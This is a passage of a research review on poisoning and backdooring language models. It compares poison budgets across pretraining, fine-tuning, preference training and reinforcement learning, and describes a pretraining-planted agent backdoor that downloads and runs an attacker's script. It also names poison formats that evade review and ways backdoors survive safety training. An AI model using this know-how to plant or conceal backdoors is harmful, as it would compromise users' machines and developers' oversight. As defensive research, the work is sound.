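The attacks in this experiment were unusually easy to dilute for two reasons. Muhamed and colleagues had chosen the smallest poison counts that had any real effect, so a slight weakening could make the attack fail. They had also selected the poison to work with the original amount of clean data. Their larger experiments did not fit either a fixed number or a fixed share well. With 900 to 1,000 clean examples and twice as many passes through the data, the smallest effective counts were nine, nine and five. The number of poisoned examples had roughly doubled, while the clean data had grown between 4.5 and 10 times.

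*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) derives another kind of intermediate rule for a very simple network, in which an attacker can make up for a smaller poisoned fraction with a stronger trigger. If the network can learn to detect the trigger, the strength needed rises only with the fourth root of the dilution, so a share 10,000 times smaller requires a trigger ten times as strong. If it can't, the trigger must be 100 times as strong. The paper offers this as a mechanism for the near-constant count, although under its formula the trigger must still get slightly stronger as the poisoned share falls.

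The learning rate can affect the number of poisoned examples an attack needs more than the amount of clean data does. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, the number needed for an 80% success rate rose from 20 to 90 as they reduced the learning rate by a factor of 16. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples at a fixed learning rate had much less effect, and between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough at every size.

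An attack's success also depends on which poisoned examples it uses. In Muhamed and colleagues' experiments, sets of the same size had success rates from 3% to 80%. For the refusal backdoor, one combination of four different examples worked 76% of the time, while four copies of the best single example never worked. Any figure such as "250 documents" therefore describes one kind of poison under one training method, and an attacker who chooses examples more carefully might need fewer.

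### What "near-constant" covers

The largest model in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. Llama 2 trained on nearly eight times as many. Anthropic, which took part in the study, wrote that it is unclear how far the trend holds as models grow. An increase in the number of poisoned documents needed could be too small to notice between 12 billion and 260 billion tokens but matter over a much wider range. Even if an attack needed two or three times as many as 250 documents, though, the attacker would have very little to write.

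It is also unclear whether the attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed number of poisoned tokens. The poisoned documents in the pretraining runs were similar in length, averaging about 1,700 tokens, so counting either one would have given the same result. Anthropic points out that an attacker who can get a single web page into the training data could make that page longer. If the model needs many separate updates, a longer page would work only if the developer's software split it into pieces and spread them over different batches.

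Souly and colleagues measured attack success during or directly after the poisoned training, before any further fine-tuning. In a small simulation of that fine-tuning, backdoors that make a model switch to German became much weaker, and in Pythia they almost disappeared. The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor may therefore be too small for it to survive in the finished model.

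Both pretraining behaviours, gibberish and a change of language, were also simple responses to a fixed phrase. In one test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), one kind of poison had average success rates of only about 1% to 9% in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, even though it made up 0.1% of the pretraining data. The trigger can also make a backdoor hard to learn. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), the trigger required ten separate strings to appear together, and most runs failed to learn the rule from 10,000 examples.

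## How do the trigger and the planted behaviour change the cost of a backdoor?

Souly and colleagues backdoored language models with 250 poisoned documents, but the planted behaviour was very simple: producing gibberish after a fixed phrase. Other backdoors can require far more documents. In an experiment from October 2026, roughly 500,000 poisoned documents gave a model a backdoor that worked on 92.7% of prompts with one trigger and 10.5% with another. The number of documents needed depends on how rare the trigger is in clean data, how strong it is, whether it is a fixed string or a general condition, and how hard the planted behaviour is to learn and retain.

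### Rare, natural and general triggers

If a trigger also occurs in clean data, every clean example that contains it trains the model to behave normally when it appears. A backdoor should therefore need more poisoned examples when its trigger is a more common word, as Shan and colleagues found for attacks on single words in image generators. If the trigger is a phrase that nobody else writes, no clean examples counteract the poisoned ones.

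But a rare trigger isn't necessarily easy to learn. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, fine-tuned web-browsing agents on about 45,000 recorded steps, plus poisoned ones in which the agent leaked the user's goal to a remote server. With 5% poison, or about 2,300 examples, a trigger that looked like ordinary accessibility text worked on 98.2% of tasks, while an equally long string of random request and session codes worked on 8.4%. Raising the poison to 25% increased the random string's success rate to 59.0%, but the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 21.6% to 11.4%.

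Boisvert and colleagues think random strings are harder to learn because they lack the patterns of natural language. Another possibility is that web pages are full of such strings and the model has learned to ignore them, though the experiment didn't test this. The trigger's length mattered much less than its content. A natural-looking trigger five times as long still worked on 90.9% of tasks.

A trigger can also be a general condition instead of a particular string. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger was the length of the input, and 90 poisoned examples were enough for an average success rate of 91%. Language models already encode each token's position, which probably makes length easy to detect. A general trigger therefore doesn't always need many poisoned examples, but conditions that the model can only detect by combining several parts of the input seem to need more, as with the trigger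 of ten separate strings in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*.

### A backdoor that runs commands

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* compares two triggers in models that otherwise went through the same training. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, 0.1% of which were poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out requests by writing terminal commands. They first fine-tuned it on example answers, then gave it safety training on pairs of better and worse answers, and then used reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

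The planted behaviour was to download a script from the attacker's web address and run it. The attacker could change the script at any time, so the backdoor would give them lasting control over the user's machine.

One trigger was a string of ten unusual punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to get into something the agent reads, such as a log or a message. The other was any file path containing the name "anthropic", which could appear in a request from someone at that company without the attacker doing anything. The researchers tested each trigger on about 1,000 prompts and sampled 32 answers per prompt. The table shows the results after all the clean post-training, averaged over three training runs.

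| Model size | File path, any of 32 tries | File path, single try | Rare string, any of 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Counting any success in 32 tries makes sense if the agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The single-try rate better reflects how likely the attack is to work in one exchange. For the rare string, if every try had an independent 1.8% chance, 32 tries would have produced at least one success on about 44% of prompts. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the backdoor evidently worked repeatedly on a few prompts and almost never on the rest.

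The gap between the two triggers may not be entirely due to the triggers themselves. The prompts with a file path were requests to set up software or machines, and one published example is a request to use a remote setup script. Downloading and running a script fits such a request. The prompts with the rare string were tasks such as checking files or disks, and the researchers had excluded any that involved downloading or installing. The file path therefore appeared in requests that better suited the planted behaviour. Models trained without poison never produced the attacker's command on either set of prompts, so the backdoor was real in both cases.

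After the first stage of post-training, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate was 92.0% on paths that never appeared in the poisoned data and 92.2% on paths that did, so the model had not simply memorised a list of paths.

#### Stating the rule or demonstrating it

The results in the table come from poisoned documents that state the rule in ordinary technical prose, as if describing how a system is supposed to work. The researchers also tried the older method of demonstrating the behaviour in made-up conversations between a user and an assistant, which was much weaker at the same poisoned fraction. With demonstrations, at least one of 32 tries on the largest model succeeded for 3.2% of prompts with the file path and 0.0% with the rare string. A single try with the file path succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 50.9% for stated rules.

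The researchers suggest that a demonstration teaches the model a way of replying, which clean conversations later overwrite. A stated rule teaches it a supposed fact, and clean post-training can teach the model to use a terminal without contradicting that fact. They didn't test this explanation directly. If it is right, a developer who searches the training data for suspicious conversations will miss the stated rules, which are the more effective poison.

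#### Surviving clean post-training

Unlike Souly and colleagues' German-switching backdoors, the agent's backdoor became stronger during post-training. Right after pretraining, the largest model hardly ever responded to the rare string, and its response to the file path varied from 1.3% to 85.0% between runs, because it had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test. The first stage of clean post-training taught it that format, and the backdoor's success rate rose to 92.0% for the file path and 13.1% for the rare string. The rates were 91.3% and 13.8% after safety training, and 92.7% and 10.5% after reinforcement learning.

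Reinforcement learning can leave a backdoor intact because it rewards the agent for finishing tasks, and clean tasks don't contain the trigger. Boisvert and colleagues saw this in a tool-using agent. Three rounds of reinforcement learning without the trigger raised the agent's task success rate from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the backdoor still worked 99.6% of the time.

Routine tests would not have revealed the backdoor either. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. After post-training, none of the poisoned models produced the attacker's command in response to 300 ordinary terminal requests.

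#### Larger models

Success rose with model size for both triggers. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through post-training, and they expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable. Results from three model sizes are limited evidence for that prediction, especially since runs of the same size differed widely. With the file path as the trigger, success rates in the three runs at 1.7 billion parameters ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

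Boisvert and colleagues found a similar rise among fine-tuned agents. With 200 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked 47% of the time in a model with 3 billion parameters and over 99% of the time in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

### Why the agent's backdoor can't be compared directly with the 250 documents

The researchers also tried much smaller amounts of poison, using the rare string and the 4-billion-parameter model. With the full 0.1%, or roughly 500,000 documents, the run they used for this comparison produced the command in at least one of 32 tries for 20.0% of prompts. The figure was 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500. With 2,500 documents, the single-try rate was 0.07%, or about one answer in 1,400.

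Each of these figures comes from a single run, and chance clearly had a large effect, since 2,500 documents did better than 50,000. Another run is even harder to explain. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded on 20.8% of prompts with the rare string. In models of the same size trained on 100 billion tokens, it averaged only 4.0%, even with ten times as many poisoned documents and a higher poisoned fraction.

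With 250 documents, the attack failed completely in all five of the researchers' runs, three of which used the file path. They didn't test the file path in the largest model with any number of documents between 250 and 500,000, so the number needed for their most effective backdoor could be anywhere in that 2,000-fold range.

It is tempting to conclude that this backdoor costs at least ten times as much as gibberish, because 2,500 documents barely worked and Souly and colleagues needed only 250. Several differences between the experiments rule that out:

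- Any random text counts as gibberish, but the agent had to produce a working command with the attacker's exact address.
- Souly and colleagues measured success during pretraining, with no post-training afterwards. The agent's backdoor had to survive three further stages.
- They counted an attack as successful if the trigger made the model's text much less predictable on average. The agent study counted the share of prompts on which the command appeared at least once in 32 tries.
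- The documents differed in length. The 250 gibberish documents averaged about 1,700 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. The agent study's documents averaged only about 200 tokens, so 2,500 of them came to about 500,000.

The two attacks used nearly the same number of poisoned tokens. The agent's backdoor still performed far worse, but nobody has shown how much of the difference comes from the planted behaviour and how much from post-training.

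### How the planted behaviour affects the cost

Comparing behaviours fairly requires training the models in the same way. Zhang, Rando and colleagues did this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), using models of up to 7 billion parameters, each pretrained on 100 billion tokens and then trained on clean data as a chatbot. They planted three triggered behaviours in separate models: producing gibberish, repeating the confidential text in the prompt, and complying with harmful requests. A fourth attack had no trigger and made the model prefer one product to another or repeat a factual mistake.

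When 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, every attack except harmful compliance had a measurable effect after post-training, meaning only that the poisoned model differed from a clean one. The gibberish attack was the most robust. At 0.1%, it produced gibberish in response to as many as 100% of triggered prompts, and it still had an effect at 0.001%, or about a million tokens. In a published example of the harmful compliance attack on the largest model, the trigger stopped the model from refusing a harmful request, but the output was repetitive nonsense. Breaking a model's output seems to be easier than making the model do something specific and useful to the attacker.

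Whether the planted behaviour fits the rest of the model's training also matters. Boisvert and colleagues' web agents leaked data nearly every time they met the natural-looking trigger. An agent trained with 5% poisoned data to visit the attacker's website did so 69% of the time. Visiting a website is no more complicated than leaking data. But an agent can carry on with its task after leaking data, whereas visiting another site takes it away from the task, and the agent's task success fell to 5%.

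The number of poisoned examples needed to plant the same kind of harm can differ widely between experiments. Boisvert and colleagues also planted a data leak in an agent that handles customer requests in a simulated shop. The leak worked 1% of the time with 80 poisoned examples and 97% of the time with 100. Pallakonda and colleagues, whose agent stole credentials when the date fell in 2026, never succeeded with fewer than 750. Their agent had to recognise any date in that year, but the models and training also differed, so the trigger may not explain the gap.

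Behaviours without a fixed output are the least understood. In *SpecGuard* (2026), a backdoor that promoted a chosen brand in conversations about technology, with no set wording, worked on 44% of matching queries. The agent study planted a fixed command and leaves open whether commands that adapt to the user's machine, or subtle flaws tailored to each piece of code, could be planted and survive as well. The attacks reported so far to need only small amounts of poisoned data mostly plant behaviours that a model can reproduce from memory.

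### Visible triggers and honest labels

In the simplest backdoors for image classifiers, the poisoned images have a visible patch and a wrong label. Both help the attacker, but a reviewer could notice either, so an attacker who wants to pass a review has to give up one or both.

Correct labels weaken the attack because the network can learn them from an image's ordinary content and ignore the trigger. If a picture of a plane has a patch on it and the label "plane", for example, the network can learn the label from the wings. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), Turner, Tsipras and Madry altered the images to make their ordinary content harder to learn from. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash left the patch out of the training images altogether and used it only at test time. They trained the network on correctly labelled images whose internal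 features resembled those of a patched image, much as in feature collision.

Correct labels make backdoor attacks harder in text too. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes clean-label text backdoors as more challenging and less explored.

### Why a stronger trigger can weaken the attack

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) proves that a bolder trigger in the training images can make a backdoor less reliable if the attacker can't make the trigger equally bold at test time. For example, an attacker can edit training pictures of stop signs freely but can only put a small sticker on a real sign.

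Their model is a linear classifier with two classes, negative and positive, whose examples scatter around opposite averages. The attacker takes negative examples that make up a fraction $\phi$ of the training set, adds a trigger of strength $\alpha$ to each, and changes their labels to positive. At test time the trigger has a fixed strength $\alpha_{\text{test}}$. With squared loss, and a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, the weight that the classifier learns to put on the trigger is approximately

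$$h(\alpha) = \frac{a\,\alpha}{b + c\,\alpha^2}$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive and don't depend on $\alpha$. The weight rises while the trigger is weak, peaks at $\alpha = \sqrt{b/c}$, and then falls. At test time the trigger adds $\alpha_{\text{test}}\,h(\alpha)$ to the classifier's score, so the attack's success also peaks and then declines.

This is because training stops adjusting the classifier for an example once the classifier gets it right with enough confidence. Suppose the trigger must add 6 points to the score before the classifier confidently labels a poisoned image as positive. If the trigger has strength 1 in training, the classifier needs a weight of 6, and a test trigger of strength 0.5 adds 3 points. If the trigger has strength 3 in training, a weight of 2 is enough, and the same test trigger adds only 1 point. A very weak training trigger doesn't work either, because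 it would need a very large weight, and training penalises large weights. Lu and colleagues' threshold for indiscriminate attacks relies on a similar effect.

Flynn and colleagues also prove that, for a wider family of losses, including the logistic loss that classifiers commonly use, the weight peaks and eventually shrinks towards zero as the training trigger gets stronger.

The researchers then checked the result on a ResNet-18 trained to tell planes from cars. About 480 of its 9,600 training images were planes labelled "car", with a two-by-two-pixel patch in one corner. The test trigger had a strength of 0.5, which changes each colour value in the patch by about 37 on the scale from 0 to 255. They varied the training strength from zero to three times the test strength. Averaged over 25 runs, attack success rose and then fell, as the theory predicts.

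Accuracy on clean images, by contrast, kept rising as the training trigger got stronger. When the trigger is obvious, the classifier can use it to fit the mislabelled planes without changing how it classifies ordinary ones. An attacker who makes the training trigger too strong therefore gets a less effective backdoor, in a model that does better on routine tests.

Adding poison can also backfire, because a larger poisoned fraction increases the weight on the trigger when the training trigger is weak but reduces it when the trigger is strong enough. The theory also predicts that a trigger works best when it changes the image in a way that clean images hardly ever vary, because the clean data then do little to counteract it. The equivalent in text is a phrase that nobody else writes.

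None of this helps the defender if the attacker can use an equally strong trigger at test time. The trigger then adds $\alpha\,h(\alpha)$ to the score, and this amount keeps rising with $\alpha$ towards a limit. When the poisoned fraction $\phi$ is small, $a$ and $c$ are both roughly proportional to $\phi$, so the effect depends on $\phi\alpha^2$. An attacker with a quarter as much poison can therefore get the same effect by doubling the trigger's strength. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* arrives at the same rule, that the strength needed is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\phi}$, for networks that can't learn to detect the trigger.

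The proofs cover linear models with two classes and idealised data, and the ResNet-18 experiment used one pair of classes and poisoned 5% of the images. It is not yet known whether the peak also appears with a few hundred poisoned examples among millions. In text, the closest equivalent of trigger strength may be conspicuousness, but a trigger phrase is usually the same in training and at test time, so the mismatch that causes the backfire is less likely to arise.

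## Is it cheaper to poison pretraining or fine-tuning?

Poisoning fine-tuning usually takes fewer examples than poisoning pretraining. In one fine-tuning experiment, 90 poisoned examples were enough to make a model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. In a pretraining experiment with the same goal, about 100 million tokens of poison had no measurable effect on the finished model's safety. But developers train models in several stages, and a later stage can undo an earlier attack. The backdoor from the 90 examples almost disappeared after one more round of clean training. Pretraining data is also much easier for an outsider to reach.

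### Supervised fine-tuning

Fine-tuning normally starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, gave an early estimate of how many poisoned examples an attack on this stage needs. They trained versions of T5, an open model from Google, on about 5,000 examples from ten classification datasets, plus 100 poisoned ones. The backdoor made the model judge any text that mentioned a certain film character as positive.

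When the poisoned examples had wrong labels, a 3-billion-parameter model misjudged 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned the character, even on tasks it had never trained on. With correct labels, it misjudged 55.6%, which rose to 77.6% with 400 poisoned examples.

The model went through the data ten times, so each poisoned example had ten chances to influence it. After two passes, the misjudgement rate was only 21.4%. With all ten passes but a tenth of the learning rate, it was 29.9%. The model learned its ordinary tasks faster than it learned the poison, but stopping early still reduced its accuracy by 4.5%, and the lower learning rate reduced it by 8.0%.

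Unlike Wan and colleagues, Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on poisoned data to plant a backdoor that makes the models comply with harmful requests. Extra clean data made as little difference to this backdoor as it had to GPT-3.5's German backdoor. GPT-3.5 needed more poisoned examples than Llama, but the reasons are hard to determine because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works.

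The harmful compliance runs are limited because each dataset contained exactly as many refusals of harmful requests as poisoned examples. The rest was harmless questions and answers, so the larger datasets added only clean data unrelated to harmful requests. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor with many more refusals per poisoned example in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. Their fine-tuning set of 24,500 examples included 4,500 refusals, and they turned 2% of those, or 90, into poison. The backdoor worked on more than 90% of triggered requests, although refusals outnumbered poisoned examples by 49 to one.

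Souly and colleagues planted the German backdoor in both pretraining and fine-tuning, which allows a rough comparison. GPT-3.5 needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples in fine-tuning, while Pythia needed about 4,100 in fully poisoned pretraining batches. But GPT-3.5 trained on one example at a time, so its poisoned examples produced 50 to 90 updates, while Pythia's produced only four. Fine-tuning therefore took far fewer examples but more updates. The models and learning rates also differed, so neither ratio can be assumed to hold between the two stages in general.

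### Where the poison falls in the training run

Souly and colleagues normally spread the poison evenly through the fine-tuning data. In further runs on Llama, they put all of it at the beginning or at the end, and both worked less well than spreading it evenly. Poison at the beginning mostly lost its effect by the end of the run because a long stretch of clean training followed.

Poisoned examples placed at the end of fine-tuning worked about as well as scattered ones if there were at least 100 of them. Twenty were enough to plant a backdoor at the beginning, but not at the end. Poisoning at the end took more examples when more clean ones came first. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation, but suggest that clean fine-tuning puts the model in a state where the planted behaviour is harder to learn. Earlier clean data offered no such protection in Pythia's pretraining.

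These runs used a constant learning rate. When the rate fell steadily during training instead, poison added at the end had almost no effect, because the last updates were too small.

### Why preference training takes a larger share

After supervised fine-tuning, many developers train the model on human preferences. In one common method, annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The language model then writes answers, and training adjusts it towards those the reward model scores highly.

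*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies an attacker who is one of the annotators and prefers the harmful answer whenever the prompt contains the trigger. The experiments used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and about 42,500 comparisons.

Poisoning just 0.5% of the comparisons (212) corrupted the reward model, which then scored the safer answer higher in 44% of triggered test pairs, down from about 75%. Passing the backdoor on to the language model was much harder and took about 5% of the comparisons (roughly 2,100).

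The second step is harder because of what the attacker controls. The language model's training aims for

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the model's answer, and $r$ is the reward model's score. The second term penalises the model for moving too far from where it started, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The attacker can corrupt $r$ but cannot write $y$.

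If the model never gives a harmful answer, the corrupted reward model can't reinforce one. Suppose the model complies with one triggered request in 1,000. During training, 2,000 triggered prompts would produce about two harmful answers, and 200 would probably produce none. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that the method tolerates wrong labels because honest annotators disagree so often.

The researchers think the poisoned share matters more here than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees. With 3% of the data poisoned, the attack failed after one pass through the prompts and worked after two. Even after two passes, it was weaker than after one pass at 5%, although two passes at 3% show the model more poisoned prompts in total. But they didn't vary the dataset's size, so it's unknown whether 2,100 poisoned comparisons would still be enough among 400,000. The required share also depends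 on the goal, since 3% was enough for a backdoor limited to one harmful topic.

Even 5% may understate how much poisoned data the attack needs. In Rando and Tramèr's main experiments, the supervised fine-tuning data was poisoned too, though they state that the attack also works without this. But when Sanderson and colleagues tested the two stages separately, poisoning 5% of the comparisons had almost no effect if the supervised fine-tuning data was clean. When they also poisoned 2% of the refusals, the attack worked on three of their four models and failed on the smallest. This fits the explanation above, because poisoned fine-tuning makes the model produce the harmful answers that the corrupted reward model then rewards.

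Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs of answers, so an attacker who controls some of the pairs has more influence. In the smallest model that Sanderson and colleagues used, poisoning 1.5% of the pairs gave a success rate of 92.8%, and poisoning 2% gave 100%, with no poison in the earlier stage. Poisoning 1% of the pairs also gave 100% when 0.5% of the refusals, or about 23 examples, were poisoned as well.

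When the preference data was clean, the backdoor from supervised fine-tuning fell to near zero in every model, with either method. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor without removing it, based on how well poisoning both stages works. Their evidence doesn't quite show that, because in those runs the poisoned preference training came straight after the poisoned fine-tuning, so the backdoor never had to recover from clean training. When they put a round of clean DPO in between, poisoning the reward model did not restore the backdoor, so clean training may well have removed most of it. The combined result is still a warning to developers who test each dataset on its own, because two amounts of poison that look harmless separately can work together.

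### What survives from pretraining

The best evidence on whether the effects of pretraining poison persist in the finished model comes from Zhang and colleagues, who put poisoned models through clean supervised fine-tuning and clean DPO. When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, three of their four attacks survived this training. The exception was the attack meant to make the model comply with harmful requests.

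The attack that made models repeat their prompts worked best in models with more than a billion parameters, where the trigger extracted more of the prompt than a hand-written attack did from clean models. The attack without a trigger promoted particular answers to 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, such as which of two mountains is taller. The models favored the promoted answers even on questions that were not in the poisoned data.

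Zhang and colleagues tested amounts below 0.1% only for the attack that makes the model produce gibberish, and 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%. The smallest amount with a clear effect was about a million tokens. The next smaller amount they tested, 100,000 tokens, had no clear effect. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents fall between those two amounts, so it is still unknown whether they would leave a working backdoor in a finished chatbot.

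The harmful-compliance attack may have failed because Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuning data included harmful requests with safe answers, which directly contradicted the planted behaviour. The models may also have been too weak to learn the behaviour, since they received only about 5% of the usual pretraining for their design.

### Why some clean data removes a backdoor faster

Further training on clean data weakens a backdoor slowly. Souly and colleagues gave Pythia five fully poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, then continued with clean text. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so going from 100 steps to 1,000 weakened it only about as much as going from 10 to 100. The model quickly stopped reacting to phrases that resembled the trigger, so a little clean training made the backdoor harder to notice while leaving much of it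 in place. In Llama, clean fine-tuning brought a backdoor's success rate to near zero, but it took about 100,000 examples.

Examples that contradict the planted behaviour weaken a backdoor much faster. Souly and colleagues simulated safety training for the German backdoor with questions in German and answers in English. They used two GPT-3.5 models, one poisoned with 90 examples out of 10,000 and the other with 180. Between 50 and 100 counterexamples greatly weakened the backdoor. With at least 100, its success rate was below 30%, though even 1,000 did not remove it completely. In Pythia, 2,000 counterexamples reduced the success rate almost to zero, whether or not the model had first had ordinary instruction tuning on 52,000 examples.

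A simplified model shows why. Let $z$ be the model's score for answering in German and $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ the resulting probability. If the training example has an English answer, the loss is $-\log(1-p)$, and its slope is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z}\big[-\log(1-p)\big] = p$$

The slope determines how hard the example pushes the score down. For an English question, the model might give German a probability of 0.001, so the example barely lowers the score. For a German question, the probability might be 0.95, which makes the push 950 times as strong. Clean data therefore does little to correct the model elsewhere if the model already behaves correctly on that data. The push from a counterexample also has to carry over to triggered prompts, which is likely if the model uses some of the same internal mechanisms to switch to German in both cases.

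None of the counterexamples contained the trigger, so a developer could use this method without knowing what the trigger is. They would, however, need to know or guess the planted behaviour and have ordinary prompts that elicit it. No such prompts exist for a model that produces gibberish only after a secret trigger, which may be why gibberish survived in Zhang and colleagues' models. A developer who knows the trigger can pair it with normal answers.

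The method can also damage useful abilities. For example, a model that learns to answer German questions in English is worse for German speakers. Developers want models to refuse harmful requests anyway, so ordinary safety training already supplies counterexamples to harmful compliance. But developers can't train a coding agent never to run commands, and the command-running backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* survived clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

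Safety training doesn't always remove backdoors. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into a model from Anthropic's Claude family, and Souly and colleagues note that these survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models. Hubinger and colleagues used far more poisoned data than a typical attacker could supply, so their result is better evidence of how durable a well-learned backdoor can be than of how little poisoned data an attacker needs to plant one.

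### Midtraining and reinforcement learning

Many developers now follow pretraining with a midtraining stage that gives more weight to high-quality text. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* leaves open whether midtraining would change how poison persists. The additional clean data could weaken a backdoor from pretraining. But if poisoned documents passed the quality checks, midtraining could strengthen the backdoor by repeating them.

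Reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checked answers, such as mathematics problems, uses no human preferences, so Sanderson and colleagues consider it essentially immune to poisoned preference labels. But an attacker can poison the tasks instead. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) added 200 poisoned tasks to datasets of 8,000 to 13,000, about 2% on average. The resulting models gave harmful answers to between 60% and 76% of triggered requests, compared with 11% to 26% for models trained on clean tasks. They report that 200 is enough regardless of the dataset's size, but the three datasets are too similar in size to test that.

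### The stages compared

The harmful compliance rows in the table give the closest comparison between stages, though the models and measures of success differ. The counts for preference training assume that both studies used the full set of about 42,500 comparisons.

| Stage | Goal | Poison count | Poisoned fraction | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (Souly and colleagues) | Gibberish | 250 documents | 0.00016% to 0.0035% of tokens | Not tested after fine-tuning |
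| Pretraining (Zhang and colleagues) | Gibberish | About 1 million tokens | 0.001% | Survived clean fine-tuning and DPO |
| Pretraining (Zhang and colleagues) | Repeating the prompt, or false beliefs | About 100 million tokens | 0.1% | Survived clean fine-tuning and DPO |
| Pretraining (Zhang and colleagues) | Harmful compliance | About 100 million tokens | 0.1% | No measurable effect on safety |
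| Supervised fine-tuning (Wan and colleagues) | Judging texts as positive | 100 examples | About 2% | Not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning (Souly and colleagues) | Switching to German | 50 to 90 examples | At most 9% of 1,000 examples, under 0.1% of 100,000 | Below 30% success after 100 counterexamples |
| Supervised fine-tuning (Sanderson and colleagues) | Harmful compliance | 90 examples | 0.4%, or 2% of refusals | Near zero after clean preference training |
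| DPO (Sanderson and colleagues) | Harmful compliance | About 850 pairs | 2% | No later clean stage tested |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning (Rando and Tramèr) | Harmful compliance | About 2,100 comparisons | 5% | No later clean stage tested |
| Reinforcement learning on checked tasks (Guo and colleagues) | Harmful compliance | 200 tasks | About 2% | No later clean stage tested |

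## What has learning theory proved about the budget for each goal?

An attacker who controls a fraction $\eta$ of the training data can, in the worst case, force an overall error of about $\eta$ on any learning method. If the attacker wants only one chosen input wrong, the same amount of poisoned data puts many more inputs at risk. The fraction at risk can reach about $\eta d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of models is. These theorems help explain why targeted attacks need little poisoned data. They count only errors on natural inputs, so they don't cover backdoors.

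### The setting

Learning theorists study a developer who picks a model from a fixed class, such as all the straight lines that could separate spam from legitimate email. The developer receives $n$ labelled examples drawn from some distribution, but an attacker has first corrupted a fraction $\eta$ of them. (This $\eta$ is not the step length in training.) The attacker knows the distribution and the learning method, and has unlimited computing power. The model's error is the chance that it mislabels a new, clean example.

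The VC dimension $d$ is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Suppose a filter flags every email with more than a certain number of exclamation marks, and training only sets the cutoff. For any single email, one cutoff flags it and another lets it through. But if one email has two exclamation marks and another has five, no cutoff flags the first and lets the second through, so $d = 1$. A straight line in a plane can split three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but it can't split any four points in all sixteen ways, so $d = 3$. A linear classifier with $m$ features has $d = m + 1$.

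### Errors on all inputs

In 1993 Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied an attacker who gets to replace each training example with probability $\eta$. They proved that no learning method can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ unless

$$\eta < \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

Equivalently, the attacker can force an error of $\eta/(1-\eta)$. An error of 10% takes about 9.1% poison.

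The proof compares two cases that the developer can't tell apart. In a simplified version, the developer starts with 1,000 clean emails, 100 of which are copies of one newsletter. In the first case the newsletter is spam, and the attacker adds 100 copies labelled legitimate. In the second it is legitimate, and the attacker adds 100 copies labelled spam. Either way, the developer sees 100 copies with each label, so any fixed choice of label is wrong in one of the two cases. In that case the filter misclassifies 10% of the mail, although the attacker supplied only 100 of the 1,100 emails, or 9.1%.

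More data doesn't help, because the two worlds still produce the same mixture. The attack is also a subpopulation attack, since the attacker finds a group about as large as the poison budget and adds one poisoned example for each clean one in the group, as in Jagielski and colleagues' majority-vote argument.

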